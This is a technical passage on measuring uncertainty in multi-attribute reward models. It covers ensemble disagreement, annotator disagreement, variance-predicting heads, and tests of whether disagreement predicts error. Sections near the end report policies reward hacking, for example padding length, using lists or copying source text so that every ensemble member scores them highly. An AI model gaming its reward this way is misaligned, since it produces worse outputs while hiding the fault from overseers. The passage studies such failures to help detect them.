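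The choice of test data can greatly change how good a head looks. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has more than 160,000 comparisons, some collected for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Suppose a helpfulness head agrees with annotators on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 35% of the harmlessness ones, because the safer response is often a refusal. On an equal mixture its accuracy would be 57.5%, and it would look almost useless. A developer auditing ArmoRM's heads on such data should report the two kinds of comparison separately. Even then, the preferred response may have been better in several ways at once.

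Mixed labels may also harm the reward model itself. In *Understanding helpfulness and harmless tension in reward models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained models on helpfulness alone, harmlessness alone and both together. The models trained on both often did worse than those trained on one. Poor results on a mixed dataset could therefore come from the test, the training or both, and finding out which requires separate test sets.

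### Checking whether the backbone represents the attribute

If an attribute still has a high uncertainty share on responses that clearly differ, a probe can help the developer find out whether the fault lies in the head or the backbone. The developer freezes the reward model and trains a new linear classifier to predict the attribute's rating from the backbone's representation of a response. If the classifier does well on held-out responses, the representation contains information about the attribute that the existing head may not be using.

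MRMBench, the benchmark Wang and colleagues built for this purpose, has probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from a safety dataset and the rest from HelpSteer. Each probe has about 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. An easy version divides the ratings into two classes and a hard version into three.

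No reward model did well on all six attributes. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the best average on the easy version, at 79.6%. It reached about 91% on harmlessness and complexity, but only 71% on helpfulness and 70% on coherence. These accuracies are not directly comparable across attributes because some labels are more common than others. Five of the 16 listed models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers may have predicted the most common label every time. A developer should compare a probe's accuracy with that baseline.

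A problem with the probe can also cause a poor result. RM-Mistral-7B scored 72.6% on coherence in the easy version and 21.4% in the hard one, well below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. The representation was the same in both tests, so the probe had probably failed to train properly.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the probes predict the results of policy training. They trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data, then trained a policy against each with PPO. The correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8 on every attribute. But more preference data probably improved all the attributes together, so this experiment can't show that better information about coherence in particular produces more coherent policies.

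MRMBench's probes predict ratings for responses to many different prompts, so a probe could do well by recognising which prompts tend to receive coherent answers. A probe used to explain an uncertainty share should instead predict which of two responses to the same prompt has the higher rating. If it succeeds where the attribute head fails, the developer should retrain the head or improve its labels. If neither can distinguish the responses, the backbone probably needs to change as well.

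## Separating annotator disagreement from ensemble disagreement

An ensemble shows how much retraining would change a score, but not whether people agree about it. A head trained by least squares learns to predict the average rating. Suppose half of all annotators give a certain kind of response a 2 for helpfulness and the other half give it a 4. With enough examples, every ensemble member will predict about 3, a rating that no annotator gave, and the members will hardly disagree. The reverse can happen with an unfamiliar response that every annotator would rate the same. Both responses in this table are constructed:

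| | Annotators' ratings | Members' scores | Variance among annotators | Variance among members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | half 2, half 4 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Response B | all 4 | 2.4, 3.3, 4.2 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

If each member $m$ predicts a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for the ratings as well as a mean $\mu_m$, the two kinds of disagreement add up to the total variance of a rating $a$:

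$$\operatorname{Var}(a) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{among annotators}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_m(\mu_m)}_{\text{among members}}.$$

More labels reduce disagreement among ensemble members but not among annotators. The previous section's rough estimate of the variance among annotators' coherence marks was 0.39. The average of 30 marks would have a variance of 0.013, so the developer would know the average almost exactly, but the next annotator would still typically differ from it by about 0.6 points. If annotators disagree because they read the rubric differently, a clearer rubric can help. If they want different things, the developer has to decide whose preferences to follow, let users choose, or favour responses that few people dislike. A low uncertainty share does not show whether the developer faces this decision.

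Annotators often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) examined a separate release of HelpSteer2's individual ratings. For 43% of responses, the helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points on the 0–4 scale, and for 24% some annotators gave a low rating and others a high one. For correctness, the figures were 42% and 24%. Correctness is less a matter of taste than helpfulness, so some of those annotators were probably mistaken. The main HelpSteer2 dataset should contain fewer such responses, because its developers removed those whose helpfulness ratings varied widely.

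### Predicting a mean and a variance for each attribute

Lou and colleagues' uncertainty-aware reward model (URM) is the closest published design to an ensemble that separates annotator disagreement from ensemble disagreement. For each attribute, it returns a mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$ that describe a normal distribution of ratings. Lou and colleagues trained the backbone and the head together on HelpSteer2 and compared two losses.

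Maximum likelihood makes the observed ratings as probable as possible. For one attribute with rating $a$, the loss is

$$-\log p(a \mid x,y) = \frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma + \text{constant}.$$

A larger $\sigma$ reduces the loss from an error but adds a penalty that grows with $\sigma$. If the prediction is off by one point, the loss, omitting the constant term, is 1.31 for $\sigma = 0.5$, 0.50 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.82 for $\sigma = 2$. The best $\sigma$ therefore matches the typical size of the error.

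Sampled regression instead draws a score $\mu + \alpha\sigma$, where $\alpha$ is a standard normal random number, and penalises its squared distance from the rating. Averaged over $\alpha$, the loss is

$$(\mu-a)^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

This loss always falls when $\sigma$ shrinks, however much the annotators disagreed. Lou and colleagues derive the same result from the gradient, and in their training runs $\sigma$ fell to around 0.01. They interpret the remaining $\sigma$ as a sign of how familiar the model is with an input. Nothing in the loss keeps $\sigma$ higher for disputed responses, so $\sigma$ can't serve as an estimate of annotator disagreement.

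URM has versions built on two existing reward models, FsfairX and Skywork. The FsfairX version uses fixed attribute weights, while the Skywork version uses an ArmoRM-style gate with two hidden layers, which Lou and colleagues trained on about 80,000 preference pairs. The gate adds little, since removing it lowers the average of URM's four RewardBench category scores only from 92.9 to 92.6. RewardBench's maintainers later found that the preference pairs overlapped with their test set. Removing the gate may not remove all of the overlap, because the Skywork model comes from the same developers as the pairs.

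The losses rank differently on RewardBench accuracy than on the quality of their variances:

| Model | Built on Skywork | Built on FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Attribute heads without variances | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| URM, sampled regression | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| URM, maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

Most of the improvement over FsfairX comes from training on HelpSteer2, since heads without variances already reach 88.3. The likelihood version, whose variances are more informative, is slightly less accurate than those heads on both backbones. The regression version is the most accurate, but Lou and colleagues also averaged the weights of two models trained with different seeds. That step alone improved its accuracy, so the table doesn't show how much sampling contributes.

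Even with the likelihood loss, the predicted variance includes the model's error as well as annotator disagreement. HelpSteer2 provides one combined rating per attribute. If individual marks have a variance of 0.39, averages of three have a variance of only 0.13. The loss adds the square of the model's error to this. If the head is typically off by half a point on some kind of response, the variance that minimizes the loss is 0.13 + 0.25 = 0.38. This is so close to 0.39 that a developer could easily mistake it for the disagreement among individual annotators, although about two-thirds of it would be the model's error.

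### What URME measures

URME is the ensemble of three URMs mentioned earlier. Lou and colleagues trained its members by maximum likelihood, with different initial heads and batches of data, and gave it two measures of uncertainty:

$$u_1 = \max_{i,j}\big(r^{(i)} - r^{(j)}\big), \qquad u_2 = \max_i \big\|\Sigma^{(i)}\big\|_F = \max_i \sqrt{\sum_a \sigma_{a,i}^4}\,.$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is member $i$'s combined reward and $\Sigma^{(i)}$ is the covariance matrix of its predicted attribute ratings. URM treats the attributes as independent, so the matrix contains only their variances.

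The reward gap $u_1$ measures ensemble disagreement. It includes member offsets and grows with the number of members. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap is 1.7 standard deviations with three members and 2.3 with five, so a threshold chosen for one ensemble won't suit a larger one.

The covariance norm $u_2$ is the largest spread of ratings that any one member predicts, so it doesn't measure how much the members' scores differ. Three members could predict helpfulness scores of 1, 2 and 4 with small variances, and $u_2$ would still be small. Lou and colleagues adopt it from reinforcement learning research as a measure of both kinds of uncertainty, but it can cover both only if the predicted variances rise when the members have too little relevant training data.

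Both measures combine the attributes into a single number. With the HelpSteer2 weights, a reward gap of 0.36 could come from a coherence gap of 0.8 or a correctness gap of 0.45, and gaps in opposite directions can cancel. The covariance norm is 0.45 whether all five attributes have a variance of 0.2 or coherence has a variance of 0.4 and the other four have 0.1 each. It also ignores the attribute weights, so uncertainty about verbosity counts as much as uncertainty about correctness. Either measure can flag a response as uncertain, but a developer can't tell from it which attribute needs more labels or a better rubric.

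URME's members already predict a mean and a variance for each attribute, so the developer can estimate the two kinds of disagreement separately. Running the two-way analysis on the predicted means gives the residual disagreement, and averaging the predicted variances estimates the annotators' part. The analysis must use the means rather than scores sampled from the predicted distributions, because sampling would add the annotator variance to the residual disagreement. In the worked coherence table, adding an annotator variance of 0.39 to the residual disagreement of 0.12 would raise the uncertainty share from 62% to 87%, even though retraining would change the scores no more than before.

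### Tests on unfamiliar inputs and in policy training

To test the measures on unfamiliar inputs, Lou and colleagues used multiplication problems with random numbers, because language models are often poor at arithmetic. URM's predicted variances and both of URME's measures were much larger on these problems than on HelpSteer2 responses. The three multiplication examples in the appendix all have correct products, so annotators with a calculator would agree about them. URM's large variances must therefore reflect the model's lack of knowledge, even though Lou and colleagues present the variance as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

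On familiar data too, a set of 2,000 held-out prompts, both models were more accurate when Lou and colleagues excluded responses with uncertain scores. These tests show that the variance can help find unreliable scores, but they do not compare it with the spread of individual annotators' ratings.

Lou and colleagues then used the scores in three ways, with GPT-4 as the judge of the results:

- In best-of-n selection, responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct won more often against reference answers as $n$ increased, with either URM or URME choosing.
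- In iterative DPO, a policy trained on all of URM's pairs did poorly. When they kept only the half of the pairs with the lowest uncertainty, the policy beat one trained with a reward model that closely matched the starting policy.
- In PPO, the policy won 60.2% of comparisons with its starting model when they used every reward as it was. Penalising responses above an uncertainty threshold of 10, 30 or 50 raised the win rate, with the best result at 50.

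The PPO thresholds are surprisingly high. Ratings between 0 and 4 can't have a variance above 4, so the variances of five attributes can't sum to more than 20. If the thresholds are sums of variances on that scale, the most successful threshold penalised only responses whose predicted variance was higher than any set of annotators could produce. In that case, the penalty probably steered the policy away from unfamiliar text, which is useful but has little to do with responses that annotators disagree about.

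### Why comparisons do not determine the variance

Ratings have a fixed scale, so a head can learn both their mean and their spread. Comparisons provide less information. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which each response's value to a random annotator is normally distributed with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability that an annotator prefers response 1 to response 2 is

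$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right).$$

Adding a constant to both means doesn't change the preference probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.5 give a probability of 92%, and so do means of 4 and 2 with standard deviations of 1. Because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier can be different for every prompt. A response with twice the predicted spread of a response to another prompt may therefore be no more controversial.

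The ordinary Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem by fixing the amount of noise, but it can then represent disagreement only as a small gap in reward. If 60% of annotators prefer one response, the model learns a gap of 0.41, whether the responses are nearly equal or people have strong and opposite views about them.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels for each response, which state whether its value exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. In effect, the labels sort responses into bad, normal and good. Let $q_k$ be the probability of exceeding threshold $k$, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ the corresponding normal score. Then $r - \tau_k = s z_k$ for each threshold, and the two equations have one solution:

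$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1 .$$

For example, suppose the thresholds are 1 and 3. If 97.7% of annotators place a response above 1 and 50% place it above 3, the normal scores are 2 and 0, so the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. If only 84.1% place it above 1 and 50% still place it above 3, the mean is still 3 but the standard deviation is 2. One threshold is not enough to find both values, because it determines only the ratio $(r-\tau)/s$.

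The solution assumes a normal distribution. A mean and a standard deviation can always fit two probabilities exactly, so we can't tell from the anchor labels whether annotators have split into two camps. Individual ratings from 0 to 4 have four thresholds instead of two, so attribute heads trained on them don't need extra anchors. Heads trained on comparisons of coherence or correctness would need a pair of anchors for each attribute.

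In simulations with a known mean and spread for every response, Fang and colleagues found that only the anchored model recovered both. On real data, they added the anchor loss, with a weight of 0.1, to a preference loss that used the fraction of annotators who chose each response. To make the anchor labels, they scored responses with a Skywork reward model or with one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a judge, then set thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

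Among 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per comparison, those with anchors scored 78.4% to 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the same model without anchors and 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, Bradley–Terry scored 59.3%, higher than two of the anchored models, which scored 56.3% and 58.2%. Models trained on HelpSteer3 did better with anchors on both benchmarks.

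Best-of-n selection with the anchored models also gave better responses, as scored by a larger reward model that served as the measure of true quality. In PPO, policies trained with the anchored models kept improving or held steady, while those trained with the unanchored model soon deteriorated. Selecting by a low quantile of the predicted distribution, such as $r - s$, worked better than selecting by a high one.

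These gains don't show that the model learned how much people disagree. The anchors brought in information from other, often stronger, models, and the Bradley–Terry baseline did not receive it. The theory also assumes that the anchor labels vary as annotators' opinions do, but a reward model gives a response the same score each time. A perfect predictor of those labels would have no uncertainty about them, however divided people were. Measuring human disagreement would require anchor labels from several people.

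### Distributions with more than one peak

A single normal distribution describes divided opinion poorly. If half the annotators rate a response 0 and half rate it 4, its peak is at 2. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a weighted mixture of normal distributions instead. Several heads on a frozen backbone each return a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. In the first stage of training, the heads have equal weights and learn from comparisons, and each head's probability for the preferred response is approximately

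$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu^+-\mu^-}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\big((s^+)^2+(s^-)^2\big)}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 2 gives 88% if the standard deviations are zero and 67% if both are 3. A head can therefore raise its standard deviations on comparisons that it predicts badly, which also reduces how much it learns from them, and specialise in others. In the second stage, the heads stay fixed while a small network learns to weight them for each prompt.

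PRISM averaged 79.1% accuracy across HelpSteer2's five attributes, compared with 76.3% for a single Bradley–Terry model on the same backbone. PRISM was more accurate on correctness (77.8% vs. 66.9%) but less accurate on complexity (74.8% vs. 79.1%).

PRISM's training encourages its heads to represent different preferences, so differences between them do not indicate an unstable score. An uncertainty share calculated from those differences would count intended variety as error. The heads also have no fixed names, so a developer would have to work out which qualities each one rewards. Zhou and colleagues call each head's variance epistemic, whereas Lou and colleagues call very similar output aleatoric. Both terms need testing, because a variance head can respond to conflicting labels and to its own errors.

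Diffusion reward models make no assumption about the distribution's shape. Wang and colleagues trained a small network on ArmoRM's 19-attribute data to turn random noise into a plausible set of attribute scores, guided by a frozen language model's representation of the response. Running the network 32 times from different noise gives a distribution of scores, which can have several peaks. The model averaged 66.2 across several benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM and 66.1 for URM.

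The match between the model's samples and individual human ratings can be measured by Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. For helpfulness, the distance between the samples and a response's human ratings was 0.80, compared with 1.03 when every response was assigned the overall distribution of ratings. For correctness, the distances were 0.85 and 1.02, but the overall distribution was slightly closer on two other measures. The model's samples formed several peaks for 63% of responses with both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. Several peaks are therefore only weak evidence that annotators disagree.

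All 32 samples come from one trained network, so their spread doesn't show how much the scores would change with retraining. To measure that, a developer would need to train several diffusion models and compare their average scores. Each average would need many samples, since the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 56.5% with one sample per response and 65.6% with 32.

### More ensemble members do not reveal more human disagreement

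*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* uses separate heads to estimate ensemble disagreement and annotator disagreement. A concept bottleneck model first predicts several readable concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then uses them to predict an overall label. In the paper's version, CREDENCE, several heads predict every concept, and the variance among their predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. Another head, trained on annotators' disagreement, predicts how ambiguous each concept is.

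The main test used restaurant reviews whose annotators could mark a concept as "unknown". The table shows how the number of heads affected two rank correlations, one between head disagreement and prediction errors, and the other between predicted ambiguity and the proportion of "unknown" marks.

| Heads | Correlation with errors | Correlation with "unknown" marks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.189 | 0.778 |
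| 5 | 0.287 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 0.298 | 0.779 |
| 15 | 0.312 | 0.776 |

Larger ensembles were better at indicating errors but no better at matching annotators' disagreement. This is partly due to the design, because the ambiguity scores come from the separate head. A more informative test was to remove that head, which lowered the correlation with annotators' disagreement to 0.356 and left the correlation with errors at 0.285. A likelihood loss similar to URM's, trained without disagreement labels, reached a correlation of 0.523 with annotators' disagreement. Training directly on annotators' disagreement therefore worked much better than inferring it from the usual labels.

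The strong match may not carry over to other data. "Unknown" marks often mean that a review doesn't mention a concept, and if every annotator chooses "unknown", they agree. With the best encoder, the correlation was 0.46 on a dataset of toxic language and 0.20 on a dataset of emotions. All the experiments used text classifiers, not reward models.

They still illustrate why the two signals need different remedies. On the restaurant reviews, accuracy was 56.6% where the heads disagreed and predicted ambiguity was low, and 85.7% where the heads agreed and predicted ambiguity was high. CREDENCE recommends more training data for the first case and human review for the second.

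A similar test for reward models would be to train an extra head for each attribute to predict the variance of individual ratings. It would be better to train on all the original ratings, because HelpSteer2's selection of the three that agree best understates the spread. Three ratings also give a very noisy estimate, since the standard error of their variance is as large as the variance itself if ratings are normally distributed. With 20 annotators, the standard error falls to about a third of the variance, so a few hundred held-out responses with 20 ratings each would provide a much better check on whether the head has learned where people disagree.

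## Testing whether disagreement predicts error

Disagreement among ensemble members is a useful warning only if their scores are wrong more often when they disagree. To test this, a developer has to compare the scores with labels that none of the members saw in training. Published tests on reward models mostly cover a single overall score. Each attribute needs its own test, because disagreement might predict errors in correctness scores but not in coherence scores.

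### A test for one attribute

The test uses pairs of responses to the same prompt that people have rated on the attribute. Each response needs several ratings, because a wrong label looks like an error by the reward model. Suppose individual coherence marks have a variance of 0.39, as estimated earlier, and five people rate each response. The difference between two average ratings then has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the averages must differ by about 0.8 before the developer can be confident which response is better. With 20 ratings per response, a difference of 0.4 is enough.

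Some pairs will remain too close to call. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), which compares language models' simulated survey answers with real ones, classes an estimate as "unresolved" if the data are too imprecise to confirm or contradict it. A developer can label these pairs the same way, calculate error rates on the rest and report how many pairs were left out. For coherence, that could be most of them, because HelpSteer2's coherence ratings vary so little. The test set should therefore include some responses that clearly differ in coherence.

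For each remaining pair, let $g_m$ be member $m$'s score for one response minus its score for the other. The developer calculates the mean and variance of this gap across the $M$ members:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m g_m, \qquad v = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m (g_m-\bar g)^2 .$$

The ensemble is wrong about a pair if $\bar g$ favours the response that people rated lower. Each member's offset cancels in its gap, so $v$ contains only residual disagreement.

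The developer then sorts the pairs by $v$, divides them into five equal bins and compares the error rates. With 1,000 pairs, an error rate of 25% in one bin has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A difference of 10 points between two bins would usually be clear, but a difference of 5 would not. The developer can also use the same data to plot accuracy against the fraction of pairs retained, discarding the pairs with the most disagreement a few at a time and recalculating the accuracy of the rest. If disagreement predicts error, accuracy rises as the retained fraction falls. *RewardUQ*'s rate of confident false predictions measures something similar at a single cut-off.

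A rising error rate is not enough, because close pairs are hard to rank whether or not the members disagree. In this constructed result for 1,000 pairs, the ensemble is wrong nearly twice as often when disagreement is high:

| Size of the mean gap | Low disagreement | High disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 30 wrong of 100 (30%) | 96 wrong of 300 (32%) |
| 0.3 or more | 32 wrong of 400 (8%) | 18 wrong of 200 (9%) |
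| All pairs | 62 wrong of 500 (12.4%) | 114 wrong of 500 (22.8%) |

Among pairs with similar gaps, however, high disagreement adds only one or two percentage points to the error rate. The difference in the bottom row arises because the high-disagreement group contains more close pairs, which a developer could have identified from the mean gap alone.

The last step is to sample pairs of responses from the trained policy, have people rate them and repeat the whole test. Even if disagreement predicted error on the original responses, it may not predict error on the policy's responses.

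### What result is good enough

The standard that disagreement must meet depends on how the developer will use it. If it only determines which pairs people check first, checking the pairs with the most disagreement needs to find more errors than checking random pairs or those with the smallest gaps. If the developer will use it to reduce an attribute's weight in policy training, the error rate should also rise with disagreement among pairs with similar gaps, both on the original responses and on the policy's. A reasonable minimum is that, in both tests, the 95% bootstrap interval for the difference in error rate between the highest and lowest disagreement bins lies above zero when prompts are resampled.

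Low disagreement is evidence that a score is right only if the pairs on which members agree most have a low error rate. If the ensemble gets 20% of those pairs wrong, disagreement may still rank pairs by risk, but agreement offers little assurance. Disagreement should not be used as a diagnostic for an attribute that fails its test, even if the other attributes pass.

### Results for single scores

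Gleave and Irving ran an early test that used synthetic labels to avoid label noise. They trained a model on a full dataset of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities. For each pair, they compared the variance of the members' predictions with the distance between the ensemble's prediction and the true probability. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members, and its highest value was 0.36, with 42 members. Even that is moderate at best, accounting for about 13% of the variation.

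Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, but this did not improve accuracy significantly over choosing at random. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so predictions made with 80% probability were correct about 80% of the time. An ensemble's average predictions can therefore reflect its overall error rate accurately even if its disagreement doesn't identify which predictions are wrong.

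*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* gives more encouraging results. Its five ensemble members started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and each learned from about 10,000 comparisons on different prompts. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied all the labels, so an "error" here means a difference from its label, which may itself be wrong. On the held-out UltraFeedback pairs mentioned earlier, the variance of the members' predicted probabilities averaged 0.0100 where the ensemble disagreed with the labels and 0.0057 where it agreed. Across ten groups of pairs ordered by variance, accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the lowest-variance group to 59.4% in the highest.

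The closeness of the ensemble's mean probability to one half predicted error better than variance did. The table compares the two measures. Its second column gives the probability that a randomly chosen error ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct prediction, which would be 0.5 by chance. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Ranking of pairs | Errors rank above correct predictions | Error rate in the most uncertain 10% | Error rate after discarding them |
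|---|---|---|---|
| Variance across members | 0.670 | 40.6% | 22.5% |
| Closeness of the mean to one half | 0.707 | 47.5% | 21.7% |

The overall error rate was 24.3%, so discarding a tenth of the pairs by variance removes less than two percentage points.

The variance of probabilities also depends partly on how close the mean probability is to 50%. If the score gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 across members, the probability has a variance of about 0.016 when the mean is 50%, but only about 0.0006 when it is 95%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much disagreement helps predict error when the means are similar. This is why the procedure above uses the variance of the score gaps.

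Averaging the five members barely improved accuracy. Individual members agreed with the labels on 74.1% to 75.2% of pairs, and the ensemble on 75.7%. If each member were right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. Inconsistent labels may explain part of the shortfall, but most of the remaining errors must be shared by several members.

### How agreement can hide errors

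As noted earlier, agreement among members can hide an error that they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this with two formulas. Suppose $J$ judges, which could be reward models, score responses to one prompt. Each judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The expected disagreement $D$, which is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, and the error variance of that mean are

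$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{(J-1)(1-\rho)}{J}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}.$$

These add up to $\sigma^2$, so for a given $\sigma^2$ any fall in disagreement means an equal rise in the error of the mean. With five judges and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean | Equivalent number of independent judges |
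|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.1 |

The formulas assume that the judges score on a common scale, that their errors average zero over the responses to a prompt and have equal variances, and that offsets between judges have been removed. The table also holds $\sigma^2$ fixed, but in practice it varies from response to response. If the correlation stays at 0.5 while $\sigma^2$ varies, disagreement predicts error well. For example, when a response is hard to score and $\sigma^2$ doubles, disagreement rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and the error variance from 0.60 to 1.20.

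Disagreement therefore predicts error when responses differ mainly in how hard they are to score, but it misleads when they differ mainly in how strongly the ensemble members' errors are correlated. The UltraFeedback results suggest that difficulty mattered more on ordinary responses. Policy training could reverse this by favouring responses that every member overrates.

A better calculation on the same scores can't solve the problem. Suppose five members all give a response about 3.5 for coherence. Its true coherence could be 3.5, or it could be 2.5 with every member overrating it by a point. The scores would be the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that detecting an error all judges share requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

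In one test on real models, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the test measured errors against another learned model, whose own errors look like errors shared by the four. A second test used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Five models together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, and their scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. But the model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so this test is weak evidence about more capable policies.

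Comparing two estimates removes some of the errors that models share. In Zerhoudi's survey study, 58% of the error variance was common to all six language models. About two-thirds of that common part was the same in every country, so it cancelled when he compared two countries. Disagreement was higher for invalid estimates than for valid ones 87% of the time for differences between countries, but only 71% of the time for single-country estimates. Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't remove a bias towards long responses, because the responses differ in length.

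### Reward hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues give the clearest examples of shared error in reward models. They compared five-member ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. In best-of-n selection of summaries with their 3-billion-parameter reward models, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's in 90% of cases with pretraining-seed ensembles, 87.3% with fine-tuning-seed ensembles and 85.3% with a single model. During policy training, quality sometimes fell while the reward kept rising, most often with single models and least often with pretraining-seed ensembles.

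The reward models disagreed more as policy training went on. Their rankings of the policy's summaries became less correlated, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak.

Even so, the policies learned several tricks that raised the scores of every member of the pretraining-seed ensemble:

- In helpful dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data.
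- Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length and copied much more of the source text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

Ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed would be unlikely to prevent these, because their members are more alike. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

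Ensembles helped least in the factual-accuracy experiment, which is the closest to training on one attribute. The improvements were small, and varying the pretraining seed made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that short summaries easily scored well with any of the reward models, perhaps because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Other attributes with an obvious shortcut may have the same problem, even if members trained on different seeds seem to agree for good reasons.

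Their evaluation also shows why labels should come from outside the ensemble's training data. They measured less reward hacking when they used a larger reward model trained on the same preferences than when they used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on them. A developer who took labels from the larger reward model would have missed some errors it shared with the ensemble.

Later work has tested disagreement on responses from trained models, though not in ordinary reward training. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* trained one language model to write responses and another to write rival responses that made the ensemble disagree. Among 1,600 labelled pairs from these models, the ensemble was wrong on 19.4% overall and on 29.7% of those above a variance threshold. These high-variance pairs made up about a third of the total and contained about half of the errors. The ensemble was still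 wrong on about 14.5% of the remaining pairs. Disagreement therefore still helped predict error after training, but this is an easier case than a policy trained to raise the reward, which moves towards responses that all the members rate highly.

Other measures of uncertainty have a similar weakness. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict a range for each score, and use held-out data to adjust the range so that it contains the true value with a chosen probability. That probability is guaranteed only if new responses resemble the held-out ones, which policy training makes less likely. To test for this problem, a developer can set ranges that contain 90% of held-out coherence ratings, then have people rate the trained policy's responses. If the ranges contain only 70% of the new ratings, the reward model underestimates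 its uncertainty about those responses.

### How a length bias improves the uncertainty share

Because the two-way analysis counts a shared bias as response variance, the bias can make an attribute look more reliable.

Take the variances from the worked coherence table and suppose that the original response variance of 0.073 reflects real coherence. Now suppose that every member also gives extra credit for length, which adds a variance of 0.16 and has nothing to do with coherence. For normally distributed scores, the results are:

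| | Without length bias | With length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Response variance | 0.073 | 0.233 |
| Residual disagreement | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Uncertainty share, one member | 62% | 34% |
| Uncertainty share, mean of five | 25% | 9% |
| Pairs in the right order, one member | 71% | 65% |
| Pairs in the right order, mean of five | 83% | 68% |

The share for the ensemble mean falls to 9%, even though the mean now puts almost a third of pairs in the wrong order. Adding members would reduce the share further but could not raise accuracy above about 69%.

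This is a realistic concern for attribute heads, since most of ArmoRM's scores correlate with length. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, because a fuller answer can be more helpful. Measuring how much of it is bias requires ratings or controlled edits.

### Checks with outside labels

The quickest check compares two groups of held-out pairs: those where people rated the longer response higher on the attribute, and those where they rated the shorter one higher. If a coherence head gets 88% of the first group right and 55% of the second, with similar disagreement among members in both, it is favouring longer responses and the disagreement doesn't reveal the bias. The developer should also check pairs of equal length, where this bias can't affect accuracy.

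If a bias is roughly constant, human labels can be used to remove it. On half of the prompts, the developer estimates how much the ensemble's gap exceeds the human gap for each extra hundred words, then subtracts this effect from the ensemble's gaps on the other half. Accuracy should improve while disagreement stays the same. Zerhoudi estimated the language models' shared bias from human answers in seven countries and used it to correct estimates for five others. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, and disagreement did not change.

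Another check compares actual accuracy with the accuracy that the uncertainty share would allow. If residual disagreement were the only source of error, an ensemble mean with uncertainty share $U_M$ would put a random pair in the right order with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{1-U_M}}{\pi}.$$

For five members that each have a share of 20%, this is 93%. Leaving out unresolved pairs should raise it further, since those are the hardest. If the ensemble gets only 75% of clearly labelled pairs right, disagreement explains only a small part of its errors.

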